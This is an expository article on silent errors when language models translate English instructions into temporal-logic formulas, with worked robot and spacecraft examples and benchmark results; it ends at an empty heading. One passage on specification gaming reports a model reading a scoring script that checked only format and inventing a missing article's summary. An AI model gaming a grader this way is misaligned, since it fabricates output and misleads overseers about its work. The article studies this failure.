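# When a Mistranslated Formula Becomes the Goal: Silent Errors in Objectives Translated from Natural Language

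## From an English instruction to a formula an agent pursues

Translation from natural language to logic turns an instruction into a formula with one exact meaning. Engineers need such formulas because the programs that compute a robot's controller or verify flight software cannot work from an English sentence. For decades, specialists wrote the formulas by hand or built translators out of grammar rules and sentence templates. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models instead. A planner, learning agent or verifier then treats the formula as the goal in place of the original sentence. If the formula is well formed but wrong, the agent can satisfy it perfectly without doing what the instruction asked.

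### Linear temporal logic

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula describes a sequence of moments. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, yes-or-no statements about a single moment, such as "the robot is in the blue region". The record of which propositions are true, moment after moment, is a trace. The usual connectives (not, and, or, if–then) combine propositions within a moment, and four operators reach across time:

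- G x, "always": x holds now and at every later moment.
- F x, "eventually": x holds at least once, now or later.
- X x, "next": x holds at the next moment.
- x U y, "until": y holds at some moment, and x holds at every moment before it.

These operators are stricter than the English words they resemble. Someone who tells a robot to stay in the blue region until it reaches the brown one may not mind if it never reaches brown, but the formula blue U brown requires it to get there. The prompt in *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) includes a sample translation with a subtler problem. The rule is that a robot in the blue region must stay in green until it reaches yellow, and the formula is G(blue → (green U yellow)). On a map whose regions do not overlap, a robot in blue is in neither green nor yellow, so it breaks the rule as soon as it enters blue and can comply only by never entering. The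 formula then holds vacuously, because the robot is never in blue. This problem can't be detected from the formula alone, since the formula would make sense on a map with overlapping regions.

The word "blue" in a formula must also be linked to an actual place, which is called grounding. A labelling function applies this link when it determines which propositions are true at each moment. Research on LTL in reinforcement learning typically assumes such a function, as Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecRLBench*. Their benchmark computes the labels from the simulator's data on the robot's position, but a robot outside a simulator has no such data. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images along with text, to label recorded episodes, and treats the model's answers as noisy.

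### From formula to behaviour

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) implements the whole chain for a model of a two-wheeled vehicle that drives among coloured regions. A language model translates the requirement into LTL, and fixed rules turn the formula back into English for the user to confirm. The tool Spot then converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as the automaton reads a trace. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading it. It accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

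Next the software combines the automaton with a simplified, finite model of the vehicle. It pairs each vehicle state x with each automaton state q, so the product tracks where the vehicle is and how far it has got with the task. The pair (x, q) can move to (x′, q′) if some control input takes the vehicle from x to x′ and the labels at x′ take the automaton from q to q′. Finally, the software searches the pairs for a controller, which is a strategy that keeps the automaton returning to accepting states whichever of the possible next states occurs.

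Every step after the translation has a mathematical guarantee, but only relative to its input. The controller is correct for the product, and the product is correct if the labels and the simplified model match the real vehicle. The automaton is correct for the formula, and no step refers back to the English sentence after the user confirms the formula. When Bayat and colleagues tested controller synthesis, they used only requirements that the language model had translated correctly. The software found a controller for 97.27% of them, and every controller it found satisfied its formula. These results cover only the steps after translation, and Bayat and colleagues left the effect of translation errors to future work.

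A learning agent can use the same construction. Its environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) forms the product of this process and an automaton. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, then needs only the current pair of states, one from the process and one from the automaton.

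Reward machines do something similar with rewards. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task and rewards the agent when it advances. In the standard example, from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an agent on a grid must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the episode with no reward. The right move from a given square differs before and after the agent gets the coffee, so the policy depends on both the agent's position and the machine's state. Other machines, such as those that language models write in *ARM-FM* (2025), also reward sub-goals like collecting a key.

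The reward machine receives only labels. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trace a four-move trip through the same office. The trip produces the labels "nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office" and earns the reward. The same trip would earn nothing if the labelling function missed the coffee, and the agent could collect the reward without any coffee if the function reported coffee where there was none. Parac and colleagues point out that most methods that learn reward machines from experience assume the labelling function never errs.

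The translated instruction may instead go to a planner or a model checker. A planner searches for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. It usually receives its problem in PDDL, the standard language for describing the objects, starting state and goal of a planning problem. It cannot check whether the goal is the one the person intended. A model checker tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula, and if one does not, it can usually return that run as a counterexample. Its result depends on both the formula and the model of the system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on the safety of language-model agents, warns that a checker with a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan.

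### Intent, sentence and formula

A person's intent, the sentence they write and the formula produced from it can all differ in meaning. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) distinguishes these in describing translation into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured signals and clock time. In one case, the user asks that a projector blackout blind remain closed for the next five minutes. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, produces a formula with F ("eventually") where G ("always") belongs, so the blind need only be closed at some point in those five minutes. The user's sentence is clear and matches what they want, but the translation is wrong. The user catches the error because the system translates the formula back into English.

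The other gap arises before translation begins, when people leave out thresholds, time limits and triggering conditions that they would supply at once if they saw the consequences. Ye and Yin argue that no translator, however capable, can recover information that nobody wrote down. Asking the person about an ambiguous sentence can fill in what they omitted, but it doesn't help when the model mistranslates a clear sentence.

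Human experts also make these errors. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and 29 researchers who had prior exposure to LTL, and found the most errors when people translated English into a formula. The project began after two members of the team heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Translation benchmarks only partly measure whether a formula captures the person's intent, because they compare the model's output with a reference formula that may not match the sentence. Bayat and colleagues generated formulas first and had language models paraphrase English renderings of them. They then reviewed by hand the paraphrases that no tested model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases. Average success rose by about ten percentage points, so a good part of the apparent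 translator error came from sentences that did not match their formulas.

### Silent errors

A formula's meaning is the set of traces that satisfy it. The translated formula φ and the intended formula φ* have trace sets L(φ) and L(φ*), and they are semantically equivalent when L(φ) = L(φ*), even if they are written differently.

Some errors can be detected without knowing φ*. A parser rejects a formula with broken syntax. A logic tool can detect that L(φ) is empty, which means the formula contradicts itself, or that L(φ) contains every trace, which means it constrains nothing. An error is silent when φ parses and some traces satisfy it while others do not, but L(φ) ≠ L(φ*). *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses "silent failures" in nearly this sense, for formulas with valid syntax and the wrong meaning. Software such as Spot can decide whether two LTL formulas are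 equivalent, but φ* usually exists only in someone's head, so there is no second formula to compare with φ.

Suppose a lecturer wants the blind closed whenever the projector is on. The intended formula is G(on → closed). Four possible translations stand in four different relations to it:

| Translated formula φ | Relation to φ* | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| not F(on and not closed) | Equivalent: L(φ) = L(φ*) | Same meaning in other symbols |
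| on → closed | Too weak: L(φ) strictly contains L(φ*) | Only the first moment counts; later the projector may run with the blind open |
| G closed | Too strong: L(φ*) strictly contains L(φ) | The blind stays closed even with the projector off |
| G(closed → on) | Neither contains the other | The projector may run with the blind open, and nobody may close the blind while the projector is off |

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines weaker and stronger formulas by the same comparison of sets. The table's last row reverses the implication, a mistake that language models do make. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several models often reversed the implication for one requirement, and that the results looked plausible on first reading. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018) calls pairs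 like the original formula and its reversal incomparable, but proposes ranking them by how many finite beginnings of traces each formula permits. That count measures how restrictive a formula is, but not whether it restricts the right things.

The effect of a translation error depends on its direction. A controller that is correct for φ produces only traces in L(φ). If φ is too strong, all of those traces also lie in L(φ*), so the controller does nothing the person ruled out. However, it may sacrifice something the person wanted, such as daylight in the lecture room, or be impossible to build. If φ is too weak, or incomparable with φ*, a correct controller may do something the person ruled out.

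Bayat and Jungers measured the difference, using reference formulas to represent intent. When their system translated each requirement only once, it issued a controller for a formula that was not equivalent to the intended one in 34.52% of cases, and for a formula that did not even imply the intended one in 22.68%. About a third of the wrong formulas were therefore merely too strong. The other two thirds did not all lead to bad behaviour, because a controller for a too-weak formula may happen to keep within the person's intent even though the formula doesn't require it to.

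### Why a better optimizer does not help

Guo and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that maximizes the probability of satisfying the given formula φ. For a policy π, this probability is Pr(π ⊨ φ), which does not include the intended formula φ*. If φ is too weak, two policies can both satisfy it every time and so both be optimal, although one always does what the person meant and the other never does. More training or a more thorough search cannot tell them apart.

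The meaning of a higher score depends on how φ relates to the intended formula φ*. If φ is too strong, every success on φ is also a success on φ*, so Pr(π ⊨ φ*) is at least Pr(π ⊨ φ), and better optimization raises this lower bound. If φ is too weak, the inequality reverses, and the score is only an upper bound on how often the agent does what the person meant. The score can then be 1 while Pr(π ⊨ φ*) is 0. If neither formula implies the other, the score gives no general bound in either direction.

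Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong task, far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer wanted. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but misses its purpose. Often the agent has to discover the gap between the two for itself. In an experiment reported in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of answers, and invented a summary of an article that was missing from its files. A silent error also leads to specification gaming, but the agent need not look for a flaw, because the goal it was given is already wrong.

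## A delivery robot whose formula drops the word "before"

Suppose someone tells a delivery robot in a research building: "Pick up the sample at the freezer before you go to the lab." The example is constructed and small enough to check by hand. It needs two atomic propositions, freezer and lab, each true while the robot is in that place. The two places do not overlap, and the robot picks up the sample as soon as it reaches the freezer. Taken literally, the sentence never orders the robot to go to the lab, but the person wants the sample delivered there. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the intended formula is

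F lab ∧ (¬lab U freezer)

The robot must reach the lab at some point. It must also reach the freezer, and stay out of the lab until it does. A language model translates the instruction as

F freezer ∧ F lab

The translated formula requires both visits but not their order. Every trace that satisfies the intended formula also satisfies the translated one, because "until" already requires the robot to reach the freezer. But a robot that enters the lab at step 2 and reaches the freezer at step 7 satisfies the translated formula and violates the intended one. The translated formula is therefore too weak, and the error is silent.

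Human experts make nearly the same mistake. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that must visit the kitchen before the office. They point out that an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which still lets the robot enter the office first. Adding ¬office U kitchen fixes this. Their catalogue of 22 reusable patterns lists "Visit", for places in any order, separately from "Ordered Visit". The delivery robot's translator has produced a Visit where the person meant an Ordered Visit. Language models also often drop part of a requirement. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, missing phrases or other missing logic were the most common fault counted in incorrect formulas, with 32 occurrences.

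### The shorter route is the wrong one

The lab is 2 steps from the robot's dock and the freezer is 6. The lab and the freezer are 5 steps apart. A planner that minimizes steps compares two routes:

- lab first: 2 + 5 = 7 steps
- freezer first: 6 + 5 = 11 steps

Both routes satisfy the translated formula, so the planner returns the 7-step route. The robot enters the lab with nothing to deliver, then goes to the freezer and picks up the sample. It stops there, with the sample still five steps from the lab, because it has visited both places.

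The planner chooses between the two routes by length alone. Both include the leg between the lab and the freezer, so the robot goes first to whichever place is nearer the dock. Dropping "before" therefore changes the route only when the lab is nearer, as it is on this map.

### The same error in a reward machine

A learning agent would receive the formula as a reward machine. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) argues that software can translate task descriptions in several formal languages, including LTL, into such machines. The machine for F freezer ∧ F lab has four states, arranged in a diamond. In u₀, the robot has visited neither place. Reaching the freezer first moves the machine to u₁, and reaching the lab first moves it to u₂. From either state, visiting the remaining place moves the machine to u₃, where the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

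Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same diamond for a robot that collects coffee and mail in any order and then takes both to an office. Their agent can learn to fetch the closer item first, which is sensible when the order doesn't matter.

The machine for the intended formula also has four states and differs only in u₂, which marks the task as half done in the mistranslated version. Here u₂ is a rejecting state, which Parac and colleagues define as unrecoverable failure. If the robot enters the lab before the freezer, the machine moves to u₂ and the episode ends without reward.

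Suppose the agent discounts its reward by a factor of 0.95 per step. Going to the lab first is then worth 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, and going to the freezer first 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57. (Toro Icarte and colleagues start discounting one step later, which gives 0.74 and 0.60 and the same ranking.) Standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, converges to the highest-value policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Here that policy goes to the lab first, which is the wrong order. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 gives the same result. Without discounting, both routes are worth 1 and the agent could settle on either.

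With the machine for the intended formula, going to the lab first would be worth 0, and the agent would learn to visit the freezer first. Its return would level off at 0.57, compared with 0.70 for the agent with the wrong machine, which would also finish its episodes four steps sooner. Anyone comparing the two training curves would conclude that the agent with the wrong goal had learned better.

### What the model checker reports

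In the only run of the planner's controller on this map, the robot is in the lab at step 2 and at the freezer from step 7 on. A model checker reports that the controller is correct, because step 2 satisfies F lab and step 7 satisfies F freezer. Nobody has written down the intended formula. Given that formula, the checker would have returned this same run as a counterexample, because the robot is in the lab before it has been to the freezer.

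A more powerful checker would not help here, because this one has already checked the only run completely. Even if the planner and the checker are separate programs, they use the same formula, so a passing check is no evidence that the translation is correct.

### How the map can hide the error

If the two distances from the dock are swapped, so that the freezer is 2 steps away and the lab is 6, going to the freezer first takes 2 + 5 = 7 steps and going to the lab first takes 6 + 5 = 11. The planner still has the wrong formula, but it now sends the robot to the freezer first. A learning agent does the same, since the values 0.70 and 0.57 have also been swapped. The robot delivers the sample correctly every time, so even the person who gave the instruction could watch it all day without noticing the error.

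The error shows up when the building changes. If someone moves the dock next to the lab, or opens a door that makes the lab the nearer of the two, the next plan sends the robot to the lab first. A trained policy may keep to its old route until someone retrains it on the new map. By then the formula may have been in use for months without trouble, so the new door seems a more likely cause than the formula.

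*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) builds a method on this kind of ambiguity. It treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and counts two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in the environment where the designer wrote them. On the swapped map, the intended and translated formulas produce the same 7-step route. A robot that reasoned this way would not conclude from the missing "before" that the order is unimportant, but a planner that takes its formula literally would act as if it were.

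Varying the starting point is a good test for this error, while ten runs from the same dock reveal no more than one run does. If half of the possible starting points are nearer the lab, each random start has an even chance of exposing the error, and ten independent starts would all miss it about one time in a thousand.

The formula in the kitchen example would pass this test on many maps. Adapted to the delivery robot, it reads F(freezer ∧ F lab), which requires the robot to reach the freezer and to be in the lab then or later. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) draws the automaton for a formula of this form. A loop on its starting state lets the robot visit the places in the wrong order, as long as it later visits them in the right one. The formula is therefore too weak, but it still produces the right behaviour on the original map, because a robot that went to the lab first would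 have to return there from the freezer, taking 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 steps instead of 11.

The mistranslated formula fails when the lab lies on the shortest way to the freezer. Suppose the direct corridor closes and the only way to the freezer leads through the lab. The robot cuts through the lab, picks up the sample and comes back in 12 steps. No route on this map satisfies the intended formula, and a planner using that formula would have reported this to the user.

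### Other wrong translations of the same sentence

Different errors in the same sentence behave quite differently on the two maps:

| Formula | Lab 2 steps away, freezer 6 | Lab 6 steps away, freezer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F lab ∧ (¬lab U freezer), as intended | Freezer first, 11 steps | Freezer first, 7 steps |
| F freezer ∧ F lab | Lab first, 7 steps | Freezer first, 7 steps |
| F(freezer ∧ F lab) | Freezer first, 11 steps | Freezer first, 7 steps |
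| F freezer ∧ (¬freezer U lab) | Lab first, 7 steps | Lab first, 11 steps |
| F(freezer ∧ X lab) | No plan | No plan |

The formula F freezer ∧ (¬freezer U lab) reverses the order. No trace satisfies both this formula and the intended one, so a robot that follows it is wrong on every map. This error distorts the meaning more than dropping "before" does, but it is easier to find, because someone who knows the instruction can spot it by watching a single run. On the original map the two errors produce the same 7 steps, so an observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour there which one the translator made.

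The formula F(freezer ∧ X lab) mistranslates "before" as "immediately before". It requires the robot to be in the lab one step after it is at the freezer, but the lab is five steps away. The formula is too strong for this building because it rules out every run, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

A missing plan doesn't show where the fault lies. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), which presents the translation system Lang2LTL, lists the result "unsatisfiable" for a command that contradicts itself by telling the robot to go to a certain classroom and never visit it. The delivery robot's contradiction comes from the translator's formula and the floor plan together, so a logic tool that examined the formula without the map would not find it.

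This error can also be silent on another map. If the freezer is in a room one step beyond the lab, and the quickest way to it leads through the lab, the robot enters the lab at step 2, the freezer at step 3 and the lab again at step 4. This path satisfies F(freezer ∧ X lab) but breaks the instruction. So neither the mistranslated formula nor the intended one implies the other, and the mistranslated formula is too strong only in buildings where the two places are far enough apart.

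The delivery can also go wrong when the translation is perfect. Suppose the model produces F lab ∧ (¬lab U freezer), but the system has tied "lab" to a teaching laboratory on another corridor. The robot fetches the sample and takes it to the wrong room. The formula is identical to the intended one, so an equivalence check against a correct reference formula would pass. The prohibition also applies to the wrong room, so the robot may now go through the real lab on its way to the freezer. Lang2LTL's results include three commands marked "incorrect grounding".

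Methods that allow for noisy sensors offer limited protection against this. Parac and colleagues' system, Prob-IRM, estimates from sensor readings how likely it is that each event occurred, which helps when a detector sometimes misfires. But a name tied to the wrong room is wrong every time, and the sensors may identify that room with full confidence. Showing people the places the robot has selected does help. Quartey's system LIMP shows users the task formula and the objects and locations it has chosen, so they can inspect them before the robot acts.

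### How often the robot does what the person meant

A simple sum combines the translator's errors with the policy's. Let q be the chance that the translation is correct, p the chance that the policy then succeeds, and s the chance that pursuing a wrong formula happens to satisfy the intent anyway. Then

success by intent = q·p + (1 − q)·s

The system reports how often the robot satisfied the formula it was given, whether or not that formula was correct. If the robot satisfies wrong formulas at rate r, the reported rate is q·p + (1 − q)·r, which exceeds the true rate by (1 − q)(r − s).

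Take q = 0.8 and p = 0.95, values chosen only for illustration. Suppose every wrong translation is the one that drops "before", and the robot pursues it as competently as it pursues the correct formula, so r is also 0.95. The value of s then depends only on where the robot starts:

| Jobs that start nearer the freezer | s | Success by intent | Success the system reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76% | 95% |
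| Half | 0.475 | 85.5% | 95% |
| All | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |

For the middle row, the sum is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.855. The translator, the policy's competence and the reported figure are the same in all three rows. A team that tested only from a dock near the freezer would measure 95% by either standard. After a move to a dock near the lab, one delivery in five would satisfy the formula but not do what the person asked, and the team's dashboard would show no change.

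The gap would remain even with a perfect policy. If p and r were both 1 and every job started nearer the lab, the system would report 100% success, but success by intent would rise only to 80%, the share of translations that are correct.

The same sum works for the other errors. If every wrong translation reverses the order, s is 0 on any map, and success by intent is 76% wherever the robot starts. If every wrong translation is F(freezer ∧ X lab), the planner finds no plan for those jobs in the original building, so r and s are both 0, and the reported rate drops to 76%, the same as the true rate. To include cases where the formula is correct but a room is wrong, q has to be the chance that both the formula and its grounding are right.

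Of these quantities, s is the hardest to measure. The system computes its own score from the translated formula, so someone has to measure s by watching what the robot does and comparing it with what the person wanted.

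## Aerospace requirements that GPT-4o turned into valid but wrong formulas

The delivery calculations were based on 80% of translations being correct, but the share can be much lower for long industrial requirements. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* tested language models on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that manages the thrusters and their fuel. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4o translated 49 requirements correctly (43.8%).

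GPT-4o's formulas contained 98.5% of the atomic propositions in the reference formulas, so they nearly always referred to the right modes, angles and signals. Most of the errors were in how GPT-4o connected these propositions, with misread timing and flattened nesting each making up nearly half. Spot could parse 100 of the 112 formulas (89.3%). Since 49 were correct, about 51 parsed but had the wrong meaning, and only 12 failed in a way that any parser would detect. These 51 are the study's "silent failures", although a few may be detectable because they are contradictions or constrain nothing. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, with 39 correct formulas and 59 that were valid but wrong.

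A team of two aerospace engineers and three verification researchers wrote the reference formulas. Two of them translated each requirement independently, the experts discussed any differences, and a senior engineer reviewed the result. The requirements are much harder than the sentences in academic benchmarks. They average 43.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15.3, and 63.2% of them nest at least two layers of logic, compared with 9.8%. An earlier translation method, NL2TL, scored about 96% on the academic sentences and 65.2% on these, even though its academic translations had to match the reference formulas symbol for symbol and its aerospace translations only had to have the same meaning.

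### A missing "eventually"

The study takes two of GPT-4o's failures apart. The requirement it labels Req01 says that in a certain navigation mode the output "will be set to" one of four computations. Let valid mean that the mode is active, and set that the output is one of the four. GPT-4o wrote

G(valid → set)

and the reference formula amounts to

G(valid → F set)

The reference actually gives each of the four computations its own F, but this makes no difference to the meaning.

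GPT-4o's formula is too strong because it requires the system to set the output as soon as the mode becomes active, while the reference formula also allows the system to set it later. If the mode becomes active at step 1 and the system sets the output at step 3, the sequence satisfies the reference formula but violates GPT-4o's. The study prefers the reference because the system may need some time to work out which computation applies.

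Verification would probably reveal this error. A model checker would return the three-step sequence as a counterexample, and an engineer investigating it would find nothing wrong with the software. But if the software happened to set the output immediately, it would satisfy both formulas and nobody would notice the difference. A synthesis tool is more worrying, since it might build a controller that picks a computation before it has the data to pick the right one.

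However, readers need engineering knowledge to see that the system may respond with a delay, because this isn't in the sentence itself. Someone who read the requirement as a description of the mode could reasonably write GPT-4o's formula. The reference is also so permissive that the system could set the output an hour later, or after the spacecraft had left the mode. Greenman and colleagues had similar trouble with the future tense in *Little Tricky Logic*. They meant "Blue will turn on" as F blue, but some people's formulas also required the light to be off at the start. The researchers accepted this as a reasonable reading of the English, although it did not match their answer.

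### "Unless" as a condition

Req02 concerns a navigation system with two inertial modules. While the system uses both, the attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Let dual mean that both modules are in use, avg that the angle is the weighted average, and exit that either of the two exceptions holds. GPT-4o's formula is then

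G((dual ∧ ¬exit) → avg)

and the reference formula is

G(dual → (avg U exit))

Every sequence that satisfies the reference also satisfies GPT-4o's formula. To see this, take any moment at which dual holds and exit does not. The reference requires avg U exit at that moment, and since exit is still false, avg must be true. That is all GPT-4o's formula asks for. The converse fails, so relative to the reference GPT-4o's formula is too weak. The table shows where they part, and adds a version of the reference with a "weak until", written W, which drops the requirement that the exit ever comes:

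| What happens | GPT-4o's formula | Reference, with U | Reference, with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is right until GPS returns, and dual mode ends | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The average is wrong in dual mode, before any exit | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Dual mode and the averaging both stop before any exit | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Dual mode continues forever with the right average and no exit | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

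In the last row, the answer key's reference formula rules out behavior that the English allows. A spacecraft that flies on two healthy modules and never regains GPS satisfies the English requirement but violates the formula, because U requires the exit to happen eventually. A model checker would therefore report a correct system as faulty. A controller built for this formula would have to switch to a single module at some point, unless GPS came back first.

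Elsewhere the same study translates "until a holds or always c holds" as (c U a) ∨ G c, where ∨ means "or". This is the weak until written out in full, so the plain U in Req02 must be the strong until. Textbooks on temporal logic call the weak until "unless". The annotators may have had the weak version in mind, as many people do when they see U. When Greenman and colleagues asked for English translations of LTL formulas, half of one group of students and 9 of the 11 in another read U as the weak until, and so did two of the researchers.

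The third row is less clear. If the system stopped using both modules without either exception, say by changing to a star tracker, the reference would still require it to output their weighted average. Probably no one wanted this. If dual mode can end only through one of the two exceptions, the case never arises, and GPT-4o's formula is equivalent to the reference with a weak until. Dual mode then lasts until an exception occurs, or forever, and both formulas require the weighted average throughout. The published reference also requires that an exception eventually occur, which is not in the original sentence.

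This argument depends on how dual is grounded. It treats dual as a lasting state, as the study's name for it, Dual_INU_Active, suggests. If the labelling function made dual true only at the moment the second module came on, GPT-4o's formula would check the average only then. The error would then be serious, because the angle could be wrong for the rest of the flight without violating the formula.

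Engineering practice offers some support for reading "unless" as a condition. Engineers use FRET, a NASA tool, to write requirements in restricted English. Katis (2022), in *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim*, lists "unless" with "if" and "when" among FRET's condition words, and "until" among its timing words.

For other exceptions, a formula of the same form is plainly wrong. One requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* allows manual override of an automatic mode except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula that permits the override if the automatic mode is selected and neither condition is active. When either condition is active, the "if" part is false and the formula holds whatever happens, so it never forbids an override. A formula for Req02 can safely leave open what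 follows the exception because that exception ends a duty, but this one imposes a ban, which GPT-5 mini's formula omits. The six models tested got this requirement right in only 17% of attempts.

### Dividing the work between a model and fixed rules

In Req2LTL, the aerospace study's own system, the language model breaks the sentence into a tree instead of writing the formula itself. Each leaf is an atomic proposition, with separate fields for the component, variable, comparison and value. The branches are "scopes", such as "always", "eventually" or an operating mode, and "relations", such as "and", "implies" or "until". The prompt tells the model to find the outermost scope first and then split the rest of the sentence, clause by clause, until only atomic propositions remain. If the sentence has no explicit scope, the tree starts with "always".

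An ordinary program then checks the tree, confirming, for example, that "eventually" has one branch below it, that "implies" has two, and that atomic propositions appear only at the ends of branches. Fixed rules convert the tree into LTL from the bottom up, so each valid tree produces exactly one formula. With GPT-4o, Req2LTL translated 88.4% of the requirements correctly, and all of its formulas parsed. With DeepSeek-V3, it translated 86.6% correctly.

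The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Converting their percentages into counts separates the silent errors from the ones that a parser would reject:

| Setup, all with GPT-4o | Correct | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, no examples | 49 | 51 | 12 |
| Req2LTL without the tree | 73 | 37 | 2 |
| Req2LTL without the step-by-step prompt | 66 | 40 | 6 |
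| Req2LTL without the check of the tree | 95 | 6 | 11 |
| Full Req2LTL | 99 | 13 | 0 |

The tree and the step-by-step prompt together account for most of the gain. Adding the check of the tree eliminates the 11 invalid formulas, but it yields only 4 more correct ones, and the number that are valid but wrong rises from 6 to 13. Chance differences between runs may explain part of this. Still, a repair can make a formula parse without making it correct, and an engineer can at least see from an invalid formula that something went wrong.

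Experts corrected all 13 remaining errors within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. They already knew which formulas were wrong because they had compared them with the references. An engineer without reference formulas would have to inspect all 112 diagrams to find the 13 errors.

The study attributes the remaining errors to ambiguous or incomplete sentences. Its example, Req04, says that on receiving a waypoint command the control system should start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". Req2LTL translated this as "eventually", which allows any delay. The reference formula uses X (next), so the adjustment must be under way at the next step. This is stricter than the English, since a system that needs two steps to start would violate the formula even if it acted as soon as it could. No LTL operator means "as soon as possible", so the engineers have to decide on a deadline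 before anyone can translate the sentence correctly.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tested six of them on 15 requirements from real software documents, with two worked examples in the prompt and five attempts at each requirement. GPT-5.2 was right on 83% of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%. About a quarter of all 450 formulas were wrong, some of them only because of badly worded propositions. The researchers counted just two with incorrect syntax, so a parser would catch almost none of the errors.

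Those percentages are rough because they come from only 15 requirements. Bayat and colleagues built a much larger test from random formulas generated with Spot. They kept 897 with distinct meanings, added 578 rewritten versions, and paired each formula with four English descriptions. The propositions are placeholders such as prop_1, so the test covers the logic but not grounding.

| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
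|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.69% | 68.98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.78% | 66.75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.03% | 59.44% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.31% | 53.53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.54% | 46.73% |

Accuracy was lower for larger formulas. The best predictor of failure was the size of the automaton that Spot builds from the formula. With the other measures held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in automaton size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. The length of the English sentence mattered much less, and its effect was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

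The 15 real requirements show the same pattern. One fairly complex requirement is about retrying a failed call setup until one of several things happens. Every model translated it correctly every time, because its wording follows the structure of an "until" formula. A short requirement says that only the person who started a call may talk and that others can only listen. The models translated it correctly in 27% of attempts. They tended to translate one half and leave out the other.

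Random formulas can have up to 80 operators and propositions and nine nested temporal operators. Few engineers would write anything like them, so Opus 4.7's 67.7% does not predict how it would do on the spacecraft requirements. Correcting the mismatched English sentences raised average success by 9.28 percentage points without examples and by 10.65 with them, but the review covered only sentences that every model had failed. If a sentence had two reasonable readings and just one model chose the reading in the answer key, nobody reviewed it, and the other models were still marked wrong.

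Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48.37% when Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions and had a language model rephrase the sentences as instructions to a robot. They attribute the drop to the model also having to ground the propositions and interpret the robot's actions, although the rephrasing may also have changed the meaning of some sentences.

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested later models on sentences from the same coloured-region data. Claude Opus 5.5 translated 74.0% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 73.3%. The models are probably better, but the rise from 48% can't be credited to them alone, because this test used a different selection of sentences and its prompts contained rules as well as examples. On two sets of simpler robot commands, Opus 5.5 scored 91.0% and 97.2%,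 and GPT-6 Astra 88.5% and 96.2%.

Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that can run on a robot. It chooses each part of the formula from a list of permitted options, so every formula it produces is valid. On the coloured-region sentences, 66.3% of its formulas were right and the rest were valid but wrong. If it finds nothing to translate, it returns the formula "true", which would leave a robot with no task because every possible behaviour satisfies it.

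The dispute over "until" also arises in this work. In one test, some commands tell a rover in a mine to stay out of one place until it reaches another, and the reference formulas use the strong U. Schön and colleagues note that the older pattern collection they drew on uses the weak version for such rules. A translator that followed the older convention would be marked wrong.

### How often people get it wrong

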